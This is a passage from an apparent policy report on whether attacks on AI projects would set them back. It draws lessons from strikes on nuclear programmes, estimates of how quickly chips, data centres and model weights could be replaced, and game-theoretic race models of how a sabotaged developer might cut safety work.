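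Sanctions did not keep the equipment out. Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) reports that Libya made substantial progress despite UN sanctions and IAEA inspections. Sanctions probably mattered mainly because Washington could offer to lift them. Fear may have influenced the timing, and the prospect of normal trade gave Gaddafi a reason to agree. He also gave up little, because after thirty years he had crates of parts and no enriched uranium. A government with a working programme would want far more in return.

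It would also want to know whether the bargain would last. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising that ended with his death.

### What a comparison of sixteen attacks can show

*Attacking the Atom*, by the political scientists Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), compares 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. In each case, a state used force against a site linked to a nuclear weapons programme to delay the development of a bomb. The list covers Allied attacks on Germany's programme in the Second World War, attacks during the Iran-Iraq War, the American bombing of Iraq in 1991, and Israel's raids on Osirak and al-Kibar.

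For each attack, they asked whether it delayed the target country's ability to build a bomb. An attack can do this directly, by destroying a plant, or indirectly, by frightening off foreign suppliers, as happened when France declined to rebuild Osirak. The length of each delay is a matter of historical judgement.

The study found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target country's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker also has the weakest legal case for using force.

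The wartime record is hard to sort into successes and failures. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the campaign against the plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs and set production back by a few months. Germany then tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. No single attack would have been enough, so the attackers had to strike repeatedly, as with Iran in 2025 and 2026.

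These are very few cases from which to draw a general rule. The 16 attacks targeted only four countries' programmes, and several attacks on the same programme are not independent evidence. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Even if such strikes worked only a quarter of the time, there would be a one-in-sixteen chance that both succeeded. Reiter also doubts that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed the country's programme at all.

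Fuhrmann and Kreps also argued in 2012 that attacking Iran was unlikely to work, partly because Iran had the skilled people to rebuild "in relatively short order". They were right that its dispersed sites would be hard to eliminate, and the most valuable uranium survived. But more than a year after the June 2025 attacks, nobody outside Iran had seen it rebuild its enrichment plants. This suggests that skill alone was not enough to rebuild quickly, although inspectors had not been back to check.

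### Attackers choose their targets

A government is more likely to attack a programme if it thinks the attack will work. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, which Israel could destroy in a single raid. Comparing only attacked programmes can therefore make attacks look more effective than they would be against other targets.

Suppose five programmes each depend on a single plant and five others each have many. An attack has an 80 percent chance of permanently stopping a programme in the first group and a 20 percent chance in the second. If states attacked all ten, they would expect to stop half. If they attacked only the five easier targets, they would see a success rate of about 80 percent, which would not show how often attacks on the other five would succeed.

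The programmes that escaped attack suggest that this has happened. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. All three programmes went on to produce nuclear weapons. An attack might have stopped them, but the governments that considered one did not think it was worth the risk.

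Selection can also distort the record in the opposite direction. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear sites. They found that attacks were more likely when the attacker believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Such a state may also want the bomb more than most, and so be more willing to rebuild. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

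For AI, the more serious problem is that the record includes few attacks on strong opponents. Fuhrmann lists several plans to attack nuclear-armed states, including American proposals to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s and Soviet plans to strike China in 1969. Neither government went ahead. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they landed far from it.

### Conditions for rebuilding

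Five conditions seem to affect whether a state rebuilds. The table compares them across the cases.

| Case | Home-grown skill | Replaceable supply | Leadership after the attack | Continuing threat | Settlement on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1981 | Moderate | Yes, by switching to enrichment | Saddam in power, Jafar released | Present, but Israel did not know the new sites | No | Rebuilt by another route |
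| Syria after 2007 | Low | No, one foreign supplier | Assad in power, Suleiman killed | High | Indirect talks with Israel, not about the reactor | Not rebuilt |
| Iran, 2010 to 2021 | High | Mostly | Largely intact | Covert, one site at a time | Sometimes | Rebuilt |
| Iran since June 2025 | High, with losses | Badly damaged | Many leaders and scientists killed | Open and repeated | Talks without a lasting deal | Fortified, with little repair |
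| Libya, not attacked | Low | No, black-market purchases | Intact | Feared | Yes | Gave up |

Technical skill matters most when it lets a state switch to a different method. Iraq could not replace its French reactor, but its engineers could build electromagnetic separators from published designs. If skill is decisive, we would expect a state whose own engineers built the destroyed plant to restart the work even after foreign suppliers withdraw, and a state that bought its plant to stop unless the supplier returns.

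Rebuilding a programme takes more than a surviving government. Saddam and Assad both stayed in power, but Saddam had Jafar, who could organise a new programme, while Assad lost Suleiman within a year. If this difference mattered, killing a project's leader should delay the work longer when it depends on that one person than when several people could take over.

A continuing threat should affect both whether and where a state rebuilds. If fear of bombing keeps Iran from repairing its exposed plants, repairs there should begin once the threat has credibly ended. If Iran still leaves them in ruins, a shortage of equipment or a decision to work only underground would be a better explanation.

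Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief suggests that an attack on a state like Iran will probably not stop it unless the attacker also offers it a reason to hold back. Libya fits this, but is weak evidence because it had so little to give up. A better test would be a state that can rebuild but accepts a deal anyway. Iran came close with the 2015 deal, and began to break its limits only after the United States withdrew.

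These conditions are hypotheses. With five conditions and five cases, it is easy to explain each result afterwards, and Iran is the only country that appears twice.

### What the United States and China would have

Both countries have the skill to rebuild. Their engineers design and train leading AI models, and most of those engineers would survive an attack on a data centre and could work elsewhere. Several companies in each country do this work, so neither country depends on one person as Syria depended on Suleiman.

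Chip supply is their weakest advantage. The most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, many of them in Taiwan, and China has less access to these chips than the United States does. A state that lost its chips could still have a model but too few machines to train the next one. How long the shortage lasted would depend on the size of the attack and how quickly the factories could replace the chips.

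The threat of repeated attack would probably restrain the United States or China less than it has restrained Iran. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither could count on bombing the other's data centres after every repair. Repeated cyberattacks are easier to imagine, but Iran's record before 2025 suggests that a skilled state rebuilds after covert sabotage and improves its defences.

A settlement like Libya's would not tempt the two powers much either. Gaddafi gave up a failing project to end his country's isolation, but neither power has a failing project or is isolated in that way. The most either could gain is a promise that its rival would stop too, which is much harder to verify than the removal of centrifuges from a warehouse.

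On these conditions, the United States and China look much more likely to rebuild than Syria was. A smaller state that buys its chips and relies on foreign engineers would be more like Syria, and an attacker might well stop its project with one strike, but such a state is also the least likely to be ahead in the race.

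## What an attack on an AI project destroys and how fast it could be replaced

How long the United States or China would need to rebuild an AI project depends on what the attack destroyed. A frontier project, which builds the most capable models of its day, needs chips, data centres with a power supply, training data, algorithms and staff, and it produces model weights. Chips and buildings are slow to replace. Weights, data and code are information, so a developer can keep copies in several places and still have them if an attack destroys one building.

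### Chips

Lost chips become easier to replace over time because the supply of new chips is growing fast. *AI chips*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, an order equal to a tenth of one quarter's sales would be a twentieth of quarterly sales nine months later.

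The world's total stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, by the same institute's estimate. If a developer's fleet grows at that rate, an attack destroys half of it, and deliveries continue as planned, the fleet returns to its size before the attack in about five months. After nine months it is 24 percent smaller than planned, compared with 50 percent on the day of the attack. The developer still loses ground to a rival that was not attacked, because the rival's fleet has also kept growing.

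According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If one cloud company loses a data center, the developer can try to rent chips from another, though other customers will usually be using them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so a government that wanted to help a developer would need to persuade or order only a few companies to supply chips.

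All this assumes that chip factories keep running. TSMC in Taiwan does nearly all the most advanced chip fabrication, and two of the three main makers of memory for AI chips are in South Korea. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argues that the Gulf war was unlikely to interrupt this supply, because chipmakers are profitable enough to outbid other users for energy and helium. TSMC, for example, spent under 3 percent of its 2024 revenue on electricity. A war over Taiwan would disrupt the supply far more. If deliveries stopped, a project that had lost half its chips could not replace them until someone built new factories.

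### China's shortage

China would find lost chips much harder to replace. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72 percent in the United States. American export controls restrict sales of the best chips, so many arrive illegally. Epoch's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in compute equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

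The middle estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million at the time.

Chinese factories could not fill a large gap in the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. One of Huawei's data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

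Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. These developers can train on domestic chips, but it costs more.

The United States could quickly increase China's computing power by allowing chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But if an American attack had just destroyed its data centres, China could hardly count on buying replacement chips from Nvidia.

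### Data centres and power

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it can supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824.

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI estimates that once the roof is on, it takes about 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. A developer with a roofed but unfinished building elsewhere could therefore start using it about five months after an attack, if the chips and power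 were ready.

Power is often the slowest part of rebuilding. Electrical Contractor, an American trade magazine, reports that connecting a large data centre to the grid now takes four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, and that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. The fastest builders get round this by applying early or generating their own electricity. A ruined data hall is much easier to replace if its grid connection and transformers survive.

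The Amazon data centres that Iran hit in March 2026 give some idea of how slow repairs can be. Drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). In April it expected repairs to take several months and advised customers to restore what they had lost from remote backups (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). By September its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline, and Amazon had given up on restoring anything held only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

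The customers who recovered did so by moving to another site. An AI developer would probably recover the same way, although these were not AI data centres.

### Weights, data and know-how

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Developers also save copies of an unfinished model during training. If a strike interrupts training, they can load the last copy onto other chips and lose only the work done since then.

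To restore a destroyed model, developers need to have kept a copy somewhere else. Each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model, so a very security-conscious developer may keep few. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to.

Training data takes up much more space, but developers can copy it as well. Text from the public web is fairly easy to collect again. Material that a developer paid experts to write would take longer to replace, but it is the easiest to back up because there is less of it.

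Algorithms survive as code and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Those people also know which ideas failed, which saves a lot of compute. Epoch estimates that most of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A team that lost its weights and every backup would have to repeat the final run but could skip most of the experiments.

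Staff are the only part of an AI project that nobody can copy, and replacing a senior researcher may take years. But few researchers work inside data centres, so an attacker would have to target them separately, as Israel did with Iran's nuclear scientists.

Covert tampering causes a different kind of loss, because the backups may contain the same fault. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide an attack. A developer that discovers the fault has to return to the last copy it trusts. If the tampering began four months earlier, the developer may lose four months of training even though every machine still works.

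### Starting from someone else's model

A developer left with no usable weights could download weights that another company has published. Losing its own would therefore set it back at most roughly the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. A leading company could be set back further, because it usually has stronger models that it has not yet released. An American project might also refuse to build on Chinese weights for fear of hidden flaws.

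Another shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. But the developer needs access to the stronger model, and a rival that had just attacked the developer would probably cut off that access.

Both shortcuts help a follower more than a leader, since the leader has no better model to copy. They also leave the developer with a system that someone else trained, or that may have picked up someone else's mistakes. The developer ought to test such a model more before relying on it, although a developer in a hurry might test it less.

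### Losing half the compute for nine months

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. Like OpenAI in 2025, it uses about half for research and training and half to serve customers. It plans to develop a model for 12 months, using 50 units throughout, and then test it for 3 months before release. On the first day, an attack destroys half its compute, and replacements arrive nine months later.

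If research and customer service share the loss equally, development runs at half speed for nine months. That puts it four and a half months behind, so the release slips from month 15 to month 19.5. The developer can try to meet the original date in three ways.

| Response | Development ends (month) | Release (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the loss equally | 16.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
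| Rent 25 units from month 3 to month 12 | 12 | 15 | None |
| Move half the surviving customer compute to research | 14.25 | 17.25 | 2.25 |
| Move all of it to research | 12 | 15 | None |
| Drop safety work during development | 15.9 | 18.9 | 3.9 |
| Skip the final tests | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 |

The table assumes that progress is proportional to compute, that work moves between machines without overhead, and that the fleet would not otherwise have grown. It also assumes that safety work uses 5 percent of development compute and that the final tests cannot start early. The last two are guesses, and a developer that used a larger share of its compute for safety would have more safety work to cut.

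Renting works even if the developer needs three months to find the chips, because it can keep them for three months after its own capacity returns. For a company with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, 25 units would be about 436,000 H100-equivalents, or about 70 percent of what SpaceXAI, another leading developer, was using at the time. Renting that many for nine months would cost about $5.7 billion at Epoch's figure of roughly $2 an hour for an H100. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so it could probably afford this. It would have more trouble finding that many free chips, particularly if the attack had hit other companies too. But competitors do make large deals with each other, and SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

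Moving compute from customers is quicker because the developer already controls it. But to keep the original date, the developer would have to stop serving customers altogether for nine months, which would be ruinous for a company with around a billion users. A government that took over the project might accept this or compensate the company. It could also take chips from firms whose work it considered less important.

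Cutting safety work saves the least time of the three options in this example. Dropping all the safety work done during development saves only 18 days, and skipping the final tests saves three months. A developer that did both would still finish almost a month late.

The example overstates the shortfall because it leaves out new deliveries, which would shrink the gap before the nine months were up. But it may also overstate how much rented chips would help, since a large training run works best on many chips in one place and the developer might find only small batches at scattered sites.

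### When cutting safety work saves time

When chips are the bottleneck, skipping a safety test saves time only if the test uses many chips or the release has to wait for it. Most of the checks that staff run on a half-trained model use few chips and don't delay the release, so cancelling them barely speeds up training. The release does have to wait for the final tests, so skipping them saves all the time they take, whatever caused the project's delay.

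A developer may be most tempted to cut its final tests when the other methods have almost made up the delay. If the developer in the example rents its 25 units in month 3 but has to return them in month 9, it will finish six weeks late, and it can recover the date by halving those tests. If it expected to be three years late, skipping three months of tests would make little difference. Partial recovery may therefore be worse for safety than a much heavier loss if the developer cares about a particular date. If it simply wants to finish as soon as possible, saving three months may seem worthwhile in both cases.

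Losing staff gives a developer a more direct reason to cut safety work. If an attack killed or drove away key engineers, managers could replace them with safety researchers, who have many of the same skills. This would make up lost time across the project, but the safety work would stop.

A project that is waiting for a building or an electrical transformer has much less reason to move safety researchers to the rebuilding, since they cannot speed up either one. Engineers with no new model to train also have time to examine the models they already have, though managers would have to let them use some of the surviving chips.

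A developer that skips checks after tampering could lose more time than it saves. If it doesn't know which copy of its model is sound, it may spend months training a faulty one. It therefore has a practical reason to test carefully, much as Iran had a reason to balance its centrifuge rotors. But it would be testing for damage to the model's performance, which might not reveal whether the model acts as the developer intends.

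### Easy to stop, hard to keep stopped

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy to set back, mainly because large data centres stand in the open and no current defence can protect them from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, so a site that normally takes 18 months would take four and a half to seven and a half years. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the work before it was finished.

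An underground site would also soon be too small. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues think a bunker would be prohibitively difficult to expand tenfold.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would stop a project for long. Developers could rebuild or move to other data centres, and they are learning to spread training over several sites and to get more from the same chips. A defender of MAIM, replying under their article, accepts that this could weaken the threat but argues that all current large-scale development is centralised enough for states to cripple. On this view, states that want deterrence to last should keep their projects vulnerable, for example by agreeing to keep compute centralised.

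The replacement figures support Wildeford and Delaney's position in the case of a single attack on an American developer. The developer's weights and staff would probably survive, it could rent or requisition chips, and more chips would arrive every quarter. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case if China is the target, or if the attacks continue and new data centres are as exposed as the old ones. They could also argue that a delay of a few months is enough. The developer in the example loses four and a half months if it does nothing to recover, and Wildeford and Delaney estimate that the American lead over China was only about six months in the years up to 2025.

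The United States has several leading AI developers. If OpenAI had lost half its compute at the end of 2025, it would still have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch's middle estimates, Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI laboratory just under a million. To set back AI development across the country, a saboteur would have to attack several of these companies at once, and again as they rebuilt.

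## What race models predict about a developer that is set back

A sabotaged developer's temptation to cut safety work depends partly on its rivals. Economists and political scientists study this choice with race models, in which developers trade safety for speed to finish first. Few of these models include sabotage, but it is easy to add by moving one developer back and solving the model again to find how much safety each side then chooses.

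### Two developers who know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the model that much of the later work builds on. Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The developer with the higher c − s finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A capability lead of 1 therefore improves a developer's position in the race as much as going from full safety to none.

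A developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how bad it thinks the rival's win would be. If e is 0, it does not mind which developer wins safely, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two developers who know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing. If it chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The follower would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − D, the chance that its system works. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

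s − D = (1 − e)s

which gives s = D/e. If the leader chose more safety than this, the follower would overtake it. If it chose less, it would be taking risks for nothing. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses D/e or 1, whichever is smaller, as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

The table applies this formula to a leader, A, and a follower, B. Enmity is 0.8 throughout, and A starts 0.6 ahead.

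| Attack | Lead afterwards | Who leads | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | A | 0.75 | 25% |
| B loses 0.2 | 0.8 | A | 1 | 0% |
| A loses 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| A loses 0.6 | 0 | Neither | 0 | 100% |
| A loses 1.2 | 0.6 | B | 0.75 | 25% |
| A loses 1.4 | 0.8 | B | 1 | 0% |

Setting the follower back makes the race safer, because the leader no longer has to neglect safety to stay ahead, but setting the leader back makes it more dangerous unless the setback is very large. With these numbers, any loss to A of less than 1.2 raises the chance of disaster, while a larger loss lowers it because B is then far enough ahead to be careful.

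This counts against sabotage as a policy, because the most likely saboteur is a follower attacking the leader. Covert attacks on Iran before 2025 never destroyed more than part of its capacity. A comparable attack on a leading AI developer would probably narrow its lead without putting it out of the race, which is the worst result an attack can have in this model.

A larger attack works only if no other developer is close behind. With more than two developers, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-place developer. Suppose a third developer is 0.1 behind B. Crippling A then leaves B with a lead of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 87.5 percent instead of zero. An attacker that cripples one of several leading American developers could easily create a closer race among the rest.

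In the model, the developer that loses (the follower) chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When A loses 1.4, its safety therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.2, which is the recklessness that the accident objection predicts. The chance of disaster still falls to zero, but only because the model assumes that A never uses its system.

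### When the developers cannot see each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for developers who know their own capability but not their rival's. With two developers, each chooses a safety level equal to its own capability divided by 1 + e, where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's capability is 1.4 and B's is 0.8, again a lead of 0.6, and enmity is 0.8, A chooses safety of 0.78 and B chooses 0.44. A wins, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

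No attack can make this race safer. If B loses 0.2, A doesn't know that its lead has grown and behaves as before. If A loses 0.5, it still wins, but it cuts its safety to 0.5 because it knows it is weaker. If A loses everything, B wins with a safety level of 0.44, so the chance of disaster is 56 percent.

These figures assume that neither side learns anything from the attack. An attacker that bombs a data centre can see some of the damage and may slow down. But a saboteur that tampers with a training run may never find out whether the tampering worked, while the victim knows that it has lost months. Covert sabotage may therefore give the victim a reason to hurry without giving the attacker a reason to slow down.

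### When the weaker side can get lucky

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the higher c − s always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If L is A's lead in c − s, then

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × L))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into a win. A lead of 0.1 wins 57 percent of the time when m is 3 and 73 percent of the time when m is 10. The next table gives the chance of disaster in this model for the earlier attacks, again with enmity at 0.8 and full information.

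| Attack | Higher score always wins | m = 10 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 38% | 10% |
| B loses 0.2 | 0% | 18% | 8% |
| A loses 0.5 | 87.5% | 74% | 16% |
| A loses 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 17% |
| A loses 1.4 | 0% | 18% | 8% |

The pattern is the same, but attacks have less effect the more luck decides the winner. When m is 3, cutting safety gives so little advantage that neither side cuts much, whoever is ahead. When m is 10, a distant follower is still dangerous. After B loses 0.2, it has a 12 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, its system has only a 29 percent chance of working safely. Nearly half of the remaining risk comes from the chance that B wins.

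Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. If AI develops similarly, sabotage will do the most harm to safety near the end of the race, when an attacker who fears losing also has the strongest reason to strike.

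Their other main result is that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy, except in very decisive races. This is because a state that knows it is far behind may compete less, although one that knows it is close behind will cut safety sharply. In one of their simulations, secrecy is safer once m, the decisiveness of the race, exceeds about 6.

The missile race of the 1950s has been used as an example of a large gap that only one side could see. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviet Union had four. The example is about the number of missiles, not skipped safety checks, but it shows that a state that thinks it has fallen behind will not necessarily give up, particularly if it can't tell how far behind it is.

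In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that the loser's system is harmless. Both sides run dangerous tests, so the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster. The larger that effect, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be less careful and each side has less reason to be careful when part of the benefit depends on its rival's behaviour. This version probably fits AI better, because a developer can lose control of a system during training or internal use, before anyone has won.

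### The laggard that still has a chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that unfolds over time. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy a system. The most powerful system it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster. But a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

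*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that under some conditions a close race is safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In its model, a laggard holds back if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. If the two sides are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety, and the risk falls if it catches up.

A simplified version of the laggard's decision explains why. Suppose it expects to lose for certain if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing happens and it loses later. A disaster costs it 1 and losing costs it e, so it should deploy when

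w > d(1 − e)/e

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If enmity is 0.8, the laggard should deploy if it has more than a 2.5 percent chance of winning. If enmity is 0.3, it needs more than a 23 percent chance. The greater the enmity, the worse the odds a laggard will accept.

The leader may deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. But if the laggard catches up, it understands its technology better and can deploy an equally powerful system more safely. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because in their model a small cut in safety decides a close race. In Stafford and colleagues' model, either side can win in any period, even from behind.

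An attack on a rival that is level in the race could therefore put it behind and give it a dangerous incentive to gamble. A heavier attack might leave it too weak to try. But a developer that loses a data centre usually keeps its staff and model weights, so it would still know how to build a powerful system and may already have one that it hasn't finished testing. This makes sabotage more likely to leave an AI developer behind but still able to compete than to put it out of the race.

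### Followers who give up

Economists who study patent races have found that a follower often stops competing. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes two players competing for a prize they cannot share. In the model, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and competition affects it, if at all, only in the first stage of the race.

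A textbook chapter, *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives a simple example. Two players take turns, and the prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each of them. On each turn a player can stay put, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. If both are two steps from the finish, the first to move takes both steps at once and wins. If the other player is set back one step, to three steps away, it can't win, so it stays put. The leader then has no reason to rush and finishes one step at a time, for a total cost of 2.

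*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that a firm that has fallen behind stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. It may have that hope if the research has several stages, since a lucky discovery can take it past the leader, or if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. AI developers have both reasons for hope, because breakthroughs are hard to predict and companies keep their best models private for months.

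If neither player drops out, they usually compete hardest when the gap between them is small. In the models in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired people in simulated patent races and gave some a head start. Players put in the most effort on average when they were tied.

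These results suggest that attacking a follower may end the race, while attacking a leader may intensify it. But they are about effort, and a developer that works harder does not necessarily work less safely. Also, a follower in a patent race gives up because the research costs more than it can expect to earn, but a government that thinks its survival depends on AI will not stop for that reason alone.

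### Gambling for resurrection

A government that is losing a war may try a desperate plan because it would lose power anyway if defeated. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke brought the idea into the formal study of war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). In their model, leaders can take such gambles partly because voters know less about the conflict than the leaders do.

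*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that leaders may gamble even when their supporters are fully informed. In its model, a leader cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of a group of important people. If the group has 200 members and the war is going badly enough that each has a 45 percent chance of supporting him, he has a 24 percent chance of keeping his job by their formula. A risky plan is equally likely to raise everyone's chance of supporting him to 55 percent or lower it to 35 percent. The plan does not improve the expected outcome of the war, but it raises his chance of keeping his job to 39 percent. If each member's chance of supporting him had started at 55 percent, a gamble of the same size would have lowered his chance of keeping his job from 76 to 61 percent.

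Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines attack without restriction. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey argue that these leaders were desperate for a peace good enough to keep them in power.

An official whose AI project has been crippled might reason in the same way. If he will lose his job for finishing late, he has little more to lose by skipping tests and hoping the system works. The comparison fails if the disaster is large enough, because a loss of control could kill him. The gamble is most tempting to someone who thinks such a disaster is unlikely, or who expects a failure to be small enough to hide.

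*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models both gambling and giving up. Two contestants pay to stay in a race, and each can make steady progress or try a risky approach that might move it forward or back. The follower always takes the risky approach, even if it is worse on average, and quits once the gap reaches a certain size. The leader normally chooses steady progress. But if the risky approach is slightly better on average, the leader also uses it when the follower is close to quitting, to try to force the follower out.

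Liu's model predicts that a sabotaged developer will become reckless after a moderate setback but give up after a severe one. How far behind it must fall before giving up grows without limit as the prize becomes more valuable. A developer that expects superintelligence to decide the world's balance of power would therefore keep gambling even when very far behind. However, the gamble in Liu's model endangers only the contestant's own progress. An AI developer that also fears an accident would have more reason to hold back.

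### Models from 2025 and 2026

Two recent models predict that an attack would make little difference to safety because competition has already driven it to the minimum. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side's security depends on its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows development, so both sides do as little of it as they can, however large the gap between them. But the formula leaves out the harm from an accident, so a state that feared one might behave differently.

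*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the risk of catastrophe does not deter states from going first. A disaster harms a state just as much if its rival causes it, so the harm cancels out when the state compares going first with going second. The argument works best if both systems would be equally dangerous. A state that thought its rival's system was safer than its own would have a reason to wait. An attack that made the rival more reckless would remove that reason.

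Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both tend to race. If both think a loss of control would be harmful enough, both pause. In between, a situation they call Subversion can arise, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

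Sabotage could move states from one of these situations to another. An attack that narrows the leader's advantage could push both sides into a race. An attack on a laggard that is already racing might lead it to stop, but only if it also fears a loss of control. The model cannot represent a state racing more recklessly after an attack, since racing always carries the same 15 percent risk.

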